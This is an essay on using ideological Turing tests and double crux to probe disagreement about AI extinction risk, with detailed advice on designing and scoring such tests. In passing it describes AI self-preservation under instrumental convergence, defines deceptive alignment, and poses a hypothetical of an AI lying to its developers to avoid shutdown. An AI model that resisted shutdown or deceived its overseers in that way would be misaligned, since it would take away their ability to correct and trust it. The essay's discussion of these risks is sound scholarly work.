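# Ideological Turing tests and double crux as probes of AI risk disagreement

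## The two exercises and the question they are meant to answer

In an ideological Turing test (ITT), someone states a view they reject, and people who hold that view judge whether the statement could have come from one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in 2011 to compare how well liberals and libertarians understand each other. In a double crux, two people who disagree look for a single point that would change either person's mind if they came to see it differently. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American non-profit that ran workshops on reasoning, introduced the exercise a few years after Caplan's proposal. People who argue about whether artificial intelligence threatens humanity have since taken up both exercises to find out why years of argument have left them far apart.

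In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Some well-known figures are further apart still. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a post in which LeCun puts it below 1%. Yampolskiy's estimate is therefore at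 least about a hundred times LeCun's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at a confident 0%. Many others fall in between. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date attached. Klainerman also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

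These figures do not all measure the same thing. An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, but as Axios points out, some people who quote a "p(doom)" mean only extinction, and others include humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates also differ in their time horizons and conditions. Still, definitions cannot explain the whole spread, since the 1,321 researchers were all asked the same question in the same words. No one has a method for calculating the answer. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, gives 10% to 20% and says that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Those who put the chance high (the concerned) and those who put it low (the skeptical) want very different things done.

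### Four possible sources of the disagreement

The simplest explanation is misunderstanding. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, gives an example from his own past in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people on the concerned side. Gowers's main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now describes his arguments of that time as "layer-1", meaning the objections that come to mind first and that the other side answered long ago. The usual answer to his main argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that an intelligent agent will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever its main objective is. On this account, an AI with a task to finish has a reason to avoid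 being switched off, even without human-like desires.

Gowers was not alone. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The more familiar experts were with the idea, the less they agreed that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field had the experts read a short passage about AI safety, their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading may not be enough to correct a misunderstanding, so misunderstanding could still explain their skepticism, but the result gives little support to the hope that skeptics would change their minds if they heard the argument.

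People may also have different evidence. When Gowers began drafting his essay, he had read nothing detailed about the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so he did not know about what he later considered its more disturbing aspects. Someone who had followed the incident closely could have understood every argument Gowers made, reasoned just as he did, and ended up more worried.

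People can also disagree because they have different priors or epistemic standards. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Suppose two people agree that a new finding is ten times more likely if AI ends in catastrophe than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their prior odds by ten. Someone who started at 1% moves to about 9%, and someone who started at 50% moves to about 91%, so they still disagree widely even though they have the same evidence and agree on how strong it is.

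Epistemic standards are a person's rules for how much weight to give different kinds of evidence, such as theoretical arguments or historical base rates. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares what LeCun and Yampolskiy said in separate interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun argued that throughout history people have found countermeasures to each new technology. Yampolskiy argued that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but would get no second chance with an existential risk. Koçak and colleagues class this as a disagreement about fact. That seems too simple, because no further fact about the history of technology would settle it. The two men differ over whether that history is a good guide to an unprecedented event. Field describes a similar contrast, borrowed from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, between an engineering approach that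 reasons from existing systems and a philosophical approach that reasons about the limit of very advanced systems.

The last candidate is a difference in values. Two people could agree about every fact and forecast, including a 10% chance of catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to continue AI development. One would halt it because no benefit could justify that gamble with other people's lives, while the other would go on because AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill millions. In real cases, differences in values are harder to separate from differences in belief. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all mentioned figures of roughly 10% to 25%. All three continue to build, perhaps because they value the benefits more than their critics do, or perhaps because they believe that a rival would build the same systems if they stopped.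 The second reason is a belief rather than a value. Values bear directly on what to do about a 10% risk, but it is much less obvious how they could explain why one person says 10% and another says 0.1%, unless they affect how each person interprets the evidence or what each counts as a catastrophe.

Some evidence on how often each kind of difference occurs comes from Koçak and colleagues, who used language models to break the podcast guests' arguments into premises and then compared some 7,500 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. They looked for "root" divergences, the ones that would remain if the pair settled everything else. About 40% of these concerned causes (what leads to what), 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values. They conclude that the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is "not a clash of values", since both treat extinction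 as unacceptable. The percentages reflect only what a set of podcast guests chose to argue in public, and the models had to infer more than 40% of the value premises because speakers left them unstated. The scheme also has no category for epistemic standards, so two people who weigh history differently would be classified as disagreeing about causes, forecasts or facts.

### Where the ideological Turing test came from

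In the original Turing test, a judge converses with a human and a machine without seeing either, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Caplan's version began with a remark by Paul Krugman, a liberal economist and newspaper columnist. Krugman told an interviewer that a liberal can say coherently what the conservative view is, because people like him listen to the other side, whereas a fierce opponent of Keynesian economics cannot even explain a Keynesian argument. Caplan, a libertarian, replied in June 2011 on Econlib, an economics website. He thought Krugman was wrong about who understands whom and right that the ability matters. (One reader complained that Caplan's quotation had dropped Krugman's opening hedge, "In my experience with these things", and so made the claim bolder than it was.)

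Caplan defined the skill as stating opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents" and proposed a way to measure it. He would join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who hold doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test with five libertarian social scientists and libertarian readers. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would. He argued that a libertarian learns Krugman's worldview as part of an economics degree, while Krugman would have to learn libertarianism in his spare time. Krugman's claim was about conservatives, but Caplan bet on libertarians because he had more confidence in them. He also insisted on comparing intellectuals with intellectuals and people in the same field with each other.

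The five real believers in each room are important to the design because they show the voters how a genuine liberal or libertarian answers the same questions.

Caplan wanted to use the test as evidence of who is right. He argued that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely if nearly everyone who can explain it comes to agree with it. He admitted that this criterion is imperfect. It may not help at all in the AI risk debate, because if concerned and skeptical people can each explain the other's view and still reject it, the criterion counts against both views. Organisers of AI risk debates have a more modest use for the test, which is to find out whether the two sides disagree because they misunderstand each other.

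The idea of restating an opponent's view before attacking it is older than Caplan's post. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport proposed in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) that each party to a debate should state the other's position to the other's satisfaction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later popularised the rule. In his version, before criticising a view, you should state it so clearly and fairly that its holder wishes they had thought of putting it that way. Under Rapoport's rule, the holder knows who is speaking and may accept a poor summary out of politeness, whereas the judges in an ITT do not know which speaker is the imitator, the person arguing for a view they do not hold. Rapoport's rule and the ITT both differ from a steelman, which is the strongest argument one can build for a position, whether or not its holders would recognise it, so even a very good steelman can fail an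 ITT because no real believer argues that way.

### Where double crux came from

An ITT can show that two people understand each other, but it doesn't give them a next step. Double crux starts from that point. Several people at CFAR developed it, including Julia Galef, Andrew Critch, Eli Tyre and Anna Salamon. Duncan Sabien, then a CFAR instructor, wrote the public account, *Double crux* (2017), for the online forum LessWrong.

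A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's mind on the main question. A double crux is a crux for both parties, on which they disagree. LessWrong's page on the technique gives the example of two people who disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. One thinks the lake has crocodiles and the other thinks it doesn't, and either would change their mind about swimming if persuaded about the crocodiles. They can stop arguing about safety in general and find out whether there are crocodiles.

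In double crux, two people who disagree about a statement A ("the lake is safe") look for a statement B ("there are no crocodiles in it") that would change either person's mind about A. One believes both statements and would give up A if B turned out to be false, while the other rejects both and would accept A if B turned out to be true. CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anyone checks it, because the two now agree that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. Ideally B is also more concrete than A and easier to test, which is the hard part in the AI risk debate. Koçak and colleagues' comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy suggests a candidate, which is whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. This may well be a crux for both of them, but nobody can settle it by simple observation.

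Both exercises took hold among the rationalists, a community that grew up from the late 2000s around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. Its members share an interest in probability, cognitive biases and changing one's mind when the evidence changes, and many of them were worried about AI long before the general public had heard of the problem. People with those interests are more troubled than most by a lasting disagreement between intelligent friends, and they like procedures. People can fail an ITT, so it tests whether they understand the other side as well as they think they do. Double crux suited the rationalists even better. Its prerequisites, according to CFAR, include a conviction that almost any well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, and CFAR names existential risk as the sort of subject it might help with. A skeptic who accepts an invitation to one of these exercises therefore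 often has to use rules and vocabulary that came largely from the concerned side.

### The inference to be tested

Together, the two exercises suggest an argument by elimination. If each side passes an ITT for the other's view, neither has misunderstood the other. If they then compare their evidence and search for a double crux, as concerned and skeptical forecasters did for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, and no shared crux resolves their disagreement, they do not differ over the facts either. So the disagreement must be about values. It matters whether this argument is sound, because more research may settle a dispute about facts or causes, whereas a dispute about values calls for negotiation. An organiser who mistakes one for the other will give both sides the wrong task.

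CFAR's handbook contains something close to the main premise. In *Double Crux*, Sabien writes that if two people are moral, intelligent and capable of mature reasoning, and they still disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs. By the same reasoning, two intelligent people who disagree without such a difference must differ in their morals, though Sabien does not draw this conclusion. He also writes that the technique had "yet to receive formal study".

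To support the argument by elimination, he cites a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two perfect reasoners share a prior P, receive different private information, I₁ and I₂, and arrive at probabilities q₁ = P(E | I₁) and q₂ = P(E | I₂) for some event E. If q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge, so that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then q₁ = q₂. But the theorem doesn't apply to people who began with different priors or who follow different rules about what counts as evidence, and the argument has no step that rules out such differences. If LeCun and Yampolskiy could each pass for the other, and no crux brought them closer, the argument would attribute their dispute to values, even though both regard extinction as unacceptable.

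## How to run and score an ideological Turing test

The argument by elimination starts from the claim that each side has passed an ideological Turing test for the other's view. A poorly designed test can pass people who misunderstand the other side's view and fail people who understand it well. An organiser has to decide whose view participants imitate, whether they write statements or answer questions live, who judges, how to mix real and imitated statements, and what counts as a pass.

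### Whose view to imitate

"Skeptic" is too broad a position to ask participants to imitate. The winning entries in an AI essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, included three very different reasons for skepticism. One essay argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years. Another argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe. A third estimated a less than 1% chance, by default, of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. A machine learning researcher who doubts deceptive alignment may have no opinion about financial markets, and might take a fluent essay about them for a fake, even though an economist who is also a skeptic would accept it.

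Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, ran into this problem in June 2011, when he took up Caplan's challenge and wrote a blog post as a liberal. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he says he had in mind a liberal with a utilitarian streak who respects mainstream economics. He admits that this kind of liberal is the most like him, and that a left-wing communitarian who distrusts economics would have been harder to imitate. A liberal imitating a libertarian must also choose whether to argue from natural rights, as Robert Nozick did, or from consequences, as David Friedman does. Somin advises future organisers to specify the type of opponent more precisely.

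A named person is the most precise target. The economist Brad DeLong set out Nozick's argument in 14 steps that same month, and a commenter at Econlib objected that more than half of the steps were claims Nozick never made. Nobody could check an essay by "a libertarian" that way. But a named person cannot judge blind, because they know which statements they wrote. The organiser can instead recruit that person's colleagues or close readers as judges. The organiser can also give up blinding and let the person openly approve the restatement, as under Rapoport's rule. According to another Econlib commenter, the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, has run debates this way.

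For a test between two camps, a short profile is a reasonable compromise. An organiser might ask imitators to answer as "a machine learning researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1%, mainly because developers will find and fix faults as systems improve". The real believers and the judges must then fit the profile too.

### Written statements or live questions

Caplan wanted an hour of live questions, which allow a judge to follow up a vague answer. Physics World's *spot the physicist* describes a similar "imitation game" used by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in which a real expert questions a group that includes an outsider. A reader of the psychology newsletter Experimental History objected to a test that used short written statements, saying that writing a paragraph is too easy and that judges should be able to ask why someone thinks what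 they do.

Live questioning makes scores harder to compare, however. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) note that judges in the sociologists' version make up their own questions, typically six to eight, and that some ask much harder ones than others. Arsal and colleagues therefore gave everyone the same task and showed the judges the transcripts one at a time. An organiser can get most of the benefits of both methods by asking a fixed set of questions and one or two follow-ups.

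Language models have made this choice more important, because they can now write the answers. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that its model Claude should be able to pass an ITT, describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise. The company's evaluation did not test this directly. It used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and a language model graded the answers, not believers. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers simulated Trump and Clinton supporters on Reddit during the 2016 election and found the model's comments hard to tell from real ones by reading them. A statistical comparison did separate the model's comments from the real ones, but it worked on whole collections of comments, and an organiser would have only a few answers, which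 participants may have edited.

If participants write at home, a good imitation may show only that they have access to a good language model. A live text chat has the same problem, since an imitator can paste each question into a model and copy out the reply. A judge also cannot rely on arguing to expose the imitation. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), models with political personas held to them more firmly when challenged, though they also produced more extreme content, which might sometimes reveal the imitation.

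It is safest to have participants type their answers in a supervised room, on computers without internet access, while the judges read them elsewhere. Typing hides faces and voices, which matters in a field where many people know each other. Real believers should write under the same conditions, or judges may pick them out by how polished their answers are.

### Questions that are hard to fake

Leah Libresco, a blogger who has run ITTs between atheists and Christians, says in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* (2013) that the atheism questions in her first test were boring and the expected answers easy to guess. When she asked odder questions the next year, the answers became more varied, and some atheists accused each other of being fakes or simply wrong. On AI risk, "What is instrumental convergence?" would have the same problem as her first questions, because anyone can learn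 the answer in five minutes.

Caplan listed the questions most likely to expose him in Econlib's *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*. He worried about questions on current events, political moods, and the vocabulary of a subculture, and about requests for arguments. When asked for arguments, he feared he would get carried away and forget that such questions also test whether he knows what believers take for granted. Requests for arguments are the most useful item on his list for AI risk. Questions about news or slang would mainly catch people who read different websites, who may still understand the view well.

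An organiser could ask participants who are imitating people concerned about AI risk: "Suppose AI systems become far more capable over the next five years and nothing goes badly wrong. How much would that reassure you?" A shallow answer is "Not at all, because disaster could still come at any moment." This answer makes the concerned view sound immune to evidence, and it misses the distinction between a system that behaves well because it shares its developers' goals and one that behaves well because it can't yet get away with anything else. Either kind could go five years without causing serious harm. Someone who actually holds the view would probably ask what else had happened in that time, such as whether researchers had learned to inspect a system's goals directly, and might say they were somewhat reassured.

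For people imitating a skeptic, a better question is: "In a safety test, an AI system lied to its developers to stop them from shutting it down. What do you make of that?" A shallow answer is "It only predicts text, so the lie means nothing." Some skeptics do say this, but the skeptic in the profile above would ask how the testers set up the situation, and whether they had told the system to pursue its goal above all else. If the fault turned out to be real, that skeptic might count it as good news, because developers can fix faults they find in tests. A concerned imitator may not think of that, because they see the same result as a warning about the faults that tests will miss.

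A good question for either side is "Which popular argument on your own side do you think is bad?" An imitator is likely to pick an argument that opponents already mock, and to give the opponents' reason for rejecting it. Real believers tend to have more specific complaints about their allies. A concerned person might object to people who base the case for AI risk on AI becoming conscious, since a system could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything. A skeptic might object to colleagues who say that language models are useless, because each new model makes that claim harder to defend and the case against extinction risk doesn't depend on it.

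Any such question is worth trying on a few real believers first. If they all give the same two-sentence answer, it is probably too easy.

### Who should judge

The judges should hold the view being imitated. A commenter on Caplan's original Econlib post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than conservatives. Arsal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Another 221 people then judged which descriptions were genuine.

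The researchers used a statistic called d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well judges could tell pretenders from people answering as themselves. It is zero when judges do no better than chance. When sighted people pretended to be blind, blind judges scored 0.94, and sighted judges who had little contact with blind people scored 0.44. Sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around scored 0.68, which was not significantly better than the other sighted judges. When blind people pretended to be sighted, sighted judges scored 0.67 and blind judges scored 0.24. The study did not test ideology, so its figures do not carry over to AI risk. Still, the results are a reason not to let concerned researchers judge imitations of skeptics, even if they work with skeptics every day.

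Outsiders can also mistake real believers for fakes. In the comments on Caplan's post, David Friedman recalls a conversation from 1964, when he was a Harvard student supporting the conservative presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. A stranger asked how he could support Goldwater, and Friedman gave a series of arguments to which the stranger had no reply. The stranger eventually asked, cautiously, whether Friedman was defending these positions as a joke.

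Insiders also make mistakes. According to Libresco, one Catholic did very well posing as an atheist because many atheist judges assumed that no Christian would like a certain webcomic. Caplan, a judge in Libresco's 2011 test, lists his clues in Econlib's *Judge the Religious Turing Test*. He took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and long discussions of the problem of evil as a sign of a fake, because he thought that argument troubled Christians more than atheists. He was at most 80% sure of any answer.

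Judges should give their reasons and their confidence as well as a verdict. Arsal and colleagues collected both, with confidence rated from 0 to 10. The reasons show whether judges caught an imitator because of a false claim about the view or an odd choice of words, and only the false claim suggests that the imitator misunderstood the view. Judges also need a manageable workload. Libresco's test had 15 participants, and one reader complained at Econlib that this was far too many to keep apart. An organiser with many statements can give each judge a small random sample.

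### Mixing and blinding the statements

Somin published his liberal essay under his own name, on a blog whose readers knew him as a libertarian. More of them thought the essay failed than thought it succeeded. He attributes this partly to readers being on their guard because they knew his politics, so "it wasn't a true Turing test at all". He suggests it may also have mattered that he left out the aggressive rhetoric many real liberals use against libertarians, and that he chose issues on which he thought the left had a relatively strong case, such as absolute poverty rather than income inequality.

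Without blinding, we can't tell which explanation is right. A reader who knows that a libertarian wrote the essay can find signs of it in almost any paragraph. Somin's readers also didn't judge essays by real liberals under the same conditions, so we don't know whether they would have accepted a mild-mannered liberal economist. Knowing the author may also make readers too generous. When Caplan posted his own attempt to sound conservative, one commenter at Econlib congratulated him on deceiving readers successfully, while another asked how these could be Turing tests when everybody knew who had written what.

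In Libresco's test, each of 15 participants answered four questions as an atheist and four as a Christian, and readers voted on which answers were real, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. An AI risk version could have ten concerned and ten skeptical participants, each writing one honest statement and one imitation of the other side. Concerned judges would read the ten honest statements by concerned participants mixed with the ten imitations by skeptics, and skeptical judges would read the other twenty statements.

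Even with names removed, other differences can give imitators away. In the street-crossing study, real blind people's descriptions averaged 338 words and the imitations only 184, so a judge could have done fairly well just by trusting the longer ones. A narrow word limit removes that clue. Organisers should also forbid personal credentials. One commenter on Libresco's article correctly identified a Christian from the phrase "when I was in seminary", because he didn't expect an atheist to dare invent it. "When I worked at DeepMind" would have the same effect in a test on AI risk, without helping judges tell who understands the arguments.

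Real believers can also spoil a test by writing what judges expect instead of what they believe. The same commenter reported that a liberal Christian's honest answers had done very badly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. He worried that believers would learn to write what a typical Christian is supposed to say, so imitators would only have to copy the stereotype. Libresco replied that she had told participants to be honest when they answered for themselves. Rewarding imitators for passing and judges for accuracy, but not real believers for sounding convincing, would also help.

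The organiser also has to choose the proportion of imitations. In Caplan's design, with one imitator among five real believers, a voter who guesses at random picks the imitator one time in six, so a perfect imitator should expect about 17% of the votes rather than 50%. The result also depends heavily on how that one person performs in one hour. The organiser learns more from roughly equal numbers of real and imitated statements. The judges should not know the exact split, because otherwise they may choose their last few answers to match it.

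### What counts as a pass

A 50% pass mark for imitators means little without a baseline, which is the rate at which the same judges accept statements by real believers. A commenter on *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, a post about a contest between supporters and opponents of social justice activism, used this mark, counting an imitator as passing if more than half of the judges called the statement genuine.

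Suppose skeptics write imitations of the concerned view, and concerned judges label 80% of the real statements and 60% of the imitations as genuine. The skeptics pass under the 50% rule, but they fall 20 percentage points short of the baseline set by the real statements.

The raw difference has a weakness of its own, because it depends on how trusting the judges are. If they call nearly everything genuine, the difference will be small even if they are good at noticing fakes. The measure d′ comes from signal-detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to give one answer. The theory assumes that each statement gives a judge some impression of authenticity, and that the judge says "genuine" when the impression is strong enough. Real statements make a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. If the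 curves have the same width, d′ is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of real statements that judges call genuine, F is the share of imitations that they call genuine, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A spreadsheet's inverse normal function does this conversion. In the example, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.60) is about 0.25, so d′ is about 0.59. If half of the statements are real, these judges are right 60% of the time, which is slightly better than chance.

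A second number, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the judges' bias. In the example it is about −0.55, and the negative sign means the judges lean towards "genuine". The judges in the street-crossing study leaned the same way, with a c of about −0.30. The table shows three panels that are about equally good at telling real statements from imitations but differ in how trusting they are.

| Judges | Real statements called genuine | Imitations called genuine | Difference | d′ |
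|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 95% | 85% | 10 points | about 0.6 |
| As in the example | 80% | 60% | 20 points | about 0.6 |
| Suspicious | 50% | 28% | 22 points | about 0.6 |

Under the 50% rule, the imitators would pass with the first two panels and fail with the third, even though their statements are equally easy for all three to detect.

A difference this size could be due to chance if there are few judgements. With n independent judgements of real statements and n of imitations, the standard error of the difference is √[H(1 − H)/n + F(1 − F)/n]. If n is 20, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the 20-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least about 2 standard errors. If n is 100, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the same difference is about 3.2 standard errors.

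If an organiser treats "no significant difference" as a pass, many people will therefore pass only because the test was too small to detect a difference. If the true rates are 80% and 60%, a test with 20 judgements of each kind will miss the difference about 70% of the time, compared with about 12% for a test with 100 of each kind.

A fairer rule is to decide in advance how large a shortfall to tolerate, and to declare a pass only if the data rule out anything larger. If the limit is 10 percentage points and the true acceptance rate is 80% for both imitators and believers, the test needs about 200 judgements of each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the pass at the usual 5% error rate. A smaller test can still show that someone failed badly, but if it doesn't, the result is inconclusive.

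These figures also assume that the judgements are independent, which they rarely are. If ten judges read the same imitation, all ten may notice the same obvious mistake. Suppose that the 100 judgements of imitations cover only ten imitations, the 100 judgements of real statements cover only ten real statements, and verdicts on the same statement have a correlation of 0.1. Each set of 100 is then worth about 53 independent judgements, and the 20-point difference shrinks from 3.2 standard errors to about 2.3. In the street-crossing study, the descriptions varied more in how genuine they seemed (a variance of 0.15) than the judges did in how trusting they were (0.06). Arsal and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for both, and an organiser with enough data should do the same. Recruiting more writers is therefore often more useful than recruiting more judges.

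### The ITT and the steelman

Participants need to know that they should sound like a believer rather than build a steelman. Caplan's conservative essay may have been quite a good steelman, since one commenter thought it might well persuade some libertarians to become more conservative. But the same commenter thought it didn't sound like an argument about illegal drugs that a real conservative would make.

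Rationalists disagree about whether people should practise passing ITTs or steelmanning. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for the ITT in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), mainly because what another person believes is a factual question. Someone who replaces another person's mistaken belief with a better one makes the mistake harder to notice and understands less accurately why that person acts as they do. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who finds it unsatisfying to engage with steelmanned versions of his own arguments because they rarely resemble his views. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a substitute argument may not serve the same purpose, because later conclusions can depend on the exact argument. Bensinger still thinks steelmanning is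 useful for coming up with new ideas. He wants the ITT to test substance, and does not care whether people can imitate their opponents' jargon or way of speaking.

Zack M. Davis takes the opposite view in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He argues that an ITT tests how well you can model someone else's model of the world, and he would usually rather model the world directly. He could not pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think learning to do so would be a good use of his time. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass an ITT for his views before they criticise him, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. He sees steelmanning as what people naturally do when they care about the answer. If a colleague suggests a flawed improvement to a computer program, a programmer fixes the suggestion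 and uses it, and Davis treats arguments the same way. He would still ask for an ITT if he suspected that someone was misrepresenting him on purpose, or if their "improved" version of an argument was worse than the original.

Part of the trouble is that the "strongest" version of a view depends on who is judging. The LessWrong post *in favor of steelmanning* (jp, 2023) argues that a steelman should be the version its builder finds strongest. Suppose a friend tells you to get a dog because dogs are joyful and keep you company. If you don't like dogs, you might ignore the point about joy, accept the one about company, and get a cat. You have learned something from your friend, but you could not pass for a dog lover. jp recommends aiming to pass the ITT during a conversation and building the steelman afterwards.

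Bensinger and Davis are mostly answering different questions. Davis has the better case if the aim is to find out whether AI is dangerous, since the best argument for skepticism may be one that no skeptic has made yet. But Davis's main objection no longer applies if the aim is to find out whether two people disagree because they misunderstand each other, since that requires getting the other person's actual beliefs right. For example, LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Someone worried about AI might improve this into the claim that AI will advance slowly enough for people to learn from small failures, and then explain why that claim is false. LeCun could accept the whole rebuttal and still trust the historical record his own argument relies on.

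## How often people pass, and what a pass shows

Researchers have run at least four experiments in which students or members of the public imitated their political opponents, and in three of them the imitators did nearly as well as real believers. According to LessWrong's page *Ideological Turing Tests*, passing an ITT is a sign that you understand the opposing ideology "on a deep level". If so, most people should find passing harder than these results suggest.

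### When judges say whether they agree

The psychologists Dawes, Singer and Lemons ran the earliest experiment in 1972, decades before Caplan named the test. They recruited students who were hawks or doves about the Vietnam War and had them write statements that a typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that a typical dove would endorse. New groups of hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements meant to represent their own side.

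On Econlib (2013), Caplan quotes the psychologist Clark McCauley's summary of the results. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves and 11 of the 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of 40 written by other doves. McCauley concludes that the doves significantly exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was. But on these counts alone, the difference between the hawks' two rejection rates is only about 1.2 standard errors, so his conclusion is weaker than it sounds unless the researchers had more detailed data.

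Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used a similar method on a larger scale. They recruited 600 people online, 100 from each of six groups: vegans and non-vegans, supporters and opponents of Covid-19 vaccines, and the two sides of the Brexit vote. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three for the opposite one. The researchers asked them to imagine chatting with, say, a vegan, and to give the reasons this person might offer. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know which side the writers were on, rated the reasons on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each reason was rated by ten people from each side.

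The researchers used two pass marks. Under the absolute criterion, an imitator's reason passed if someone who held the view gave it a 6 ("agree") or a 7 ("strongly agree"). Under the relative criterion, the pass mark was the average rating that believers gave to reasons from their own side, rounded to the nearest whole number. Remainers, for example, gave each other's reasons an average of 5.12, so a Leaver's reason for remaining passed if a Remainer gave it at least a 5.

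| View being argued | Average rating of real believers' reasons | Average rating of imitators' reasons | Imitators' pass rate, absolute | Imitators' pass rate, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Non-vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For Covid vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against Covid vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Leave the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
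| Remain in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

(One row is odd. An average of 5.57 rounds to 6, so the two criteria should give the same pass rate for people imitating opponents of vaccines, but the published figures are 49% and 54%.)

The non-vegan row shows why the baseline matters. Vegans look very bad at imitating non-vegans on the absolute criterion, but non-vegans were also lukewarm about their own side's reasons. Their average of 4.49 rounds to 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation could pass the relative test even if no non-vegan agreed with it. The 71% is therefore weak evidence that vegans understand non-vegans. Non-vegans, like AI risk skeptics, may not share much of a position to imitate.

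The percentages are shares of individual reasons that passed, and it is harder for a person to pass on all three. If each reason has a 64% chance of passing, independently of the others, about a quarter of people will pass on all three. Brand and colleagues leave open whether their pass rates are surprisingly high or low. The average ratings are easier to interpret. Imitators' averages were within 0.3 points of real believers' on veganism and Brexit, and 0.6 to 0.75 points lower on vaccines.

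### When judges try to spot the imitators

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, describes an experiment closer to Caplan's idea. In 2019, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans then read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, for a bonus of up to $4.

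The readers did no better than chance (a d′ of about zero), even on statements presented as coming from their own party. They gave about 12,000 verdicts in all, so a small sample can't explain this. They said "real" too often, and they were no more accurate when they felt confident. The writers couldn't tell how well they had done either.

Unlike the blind judges in the street-crossing study, members of a party were no better than their opponents at spotting people pretending to belong to it. This suggests that 100 words on why someone is a Democrat contain very little that only a Democrat would know.

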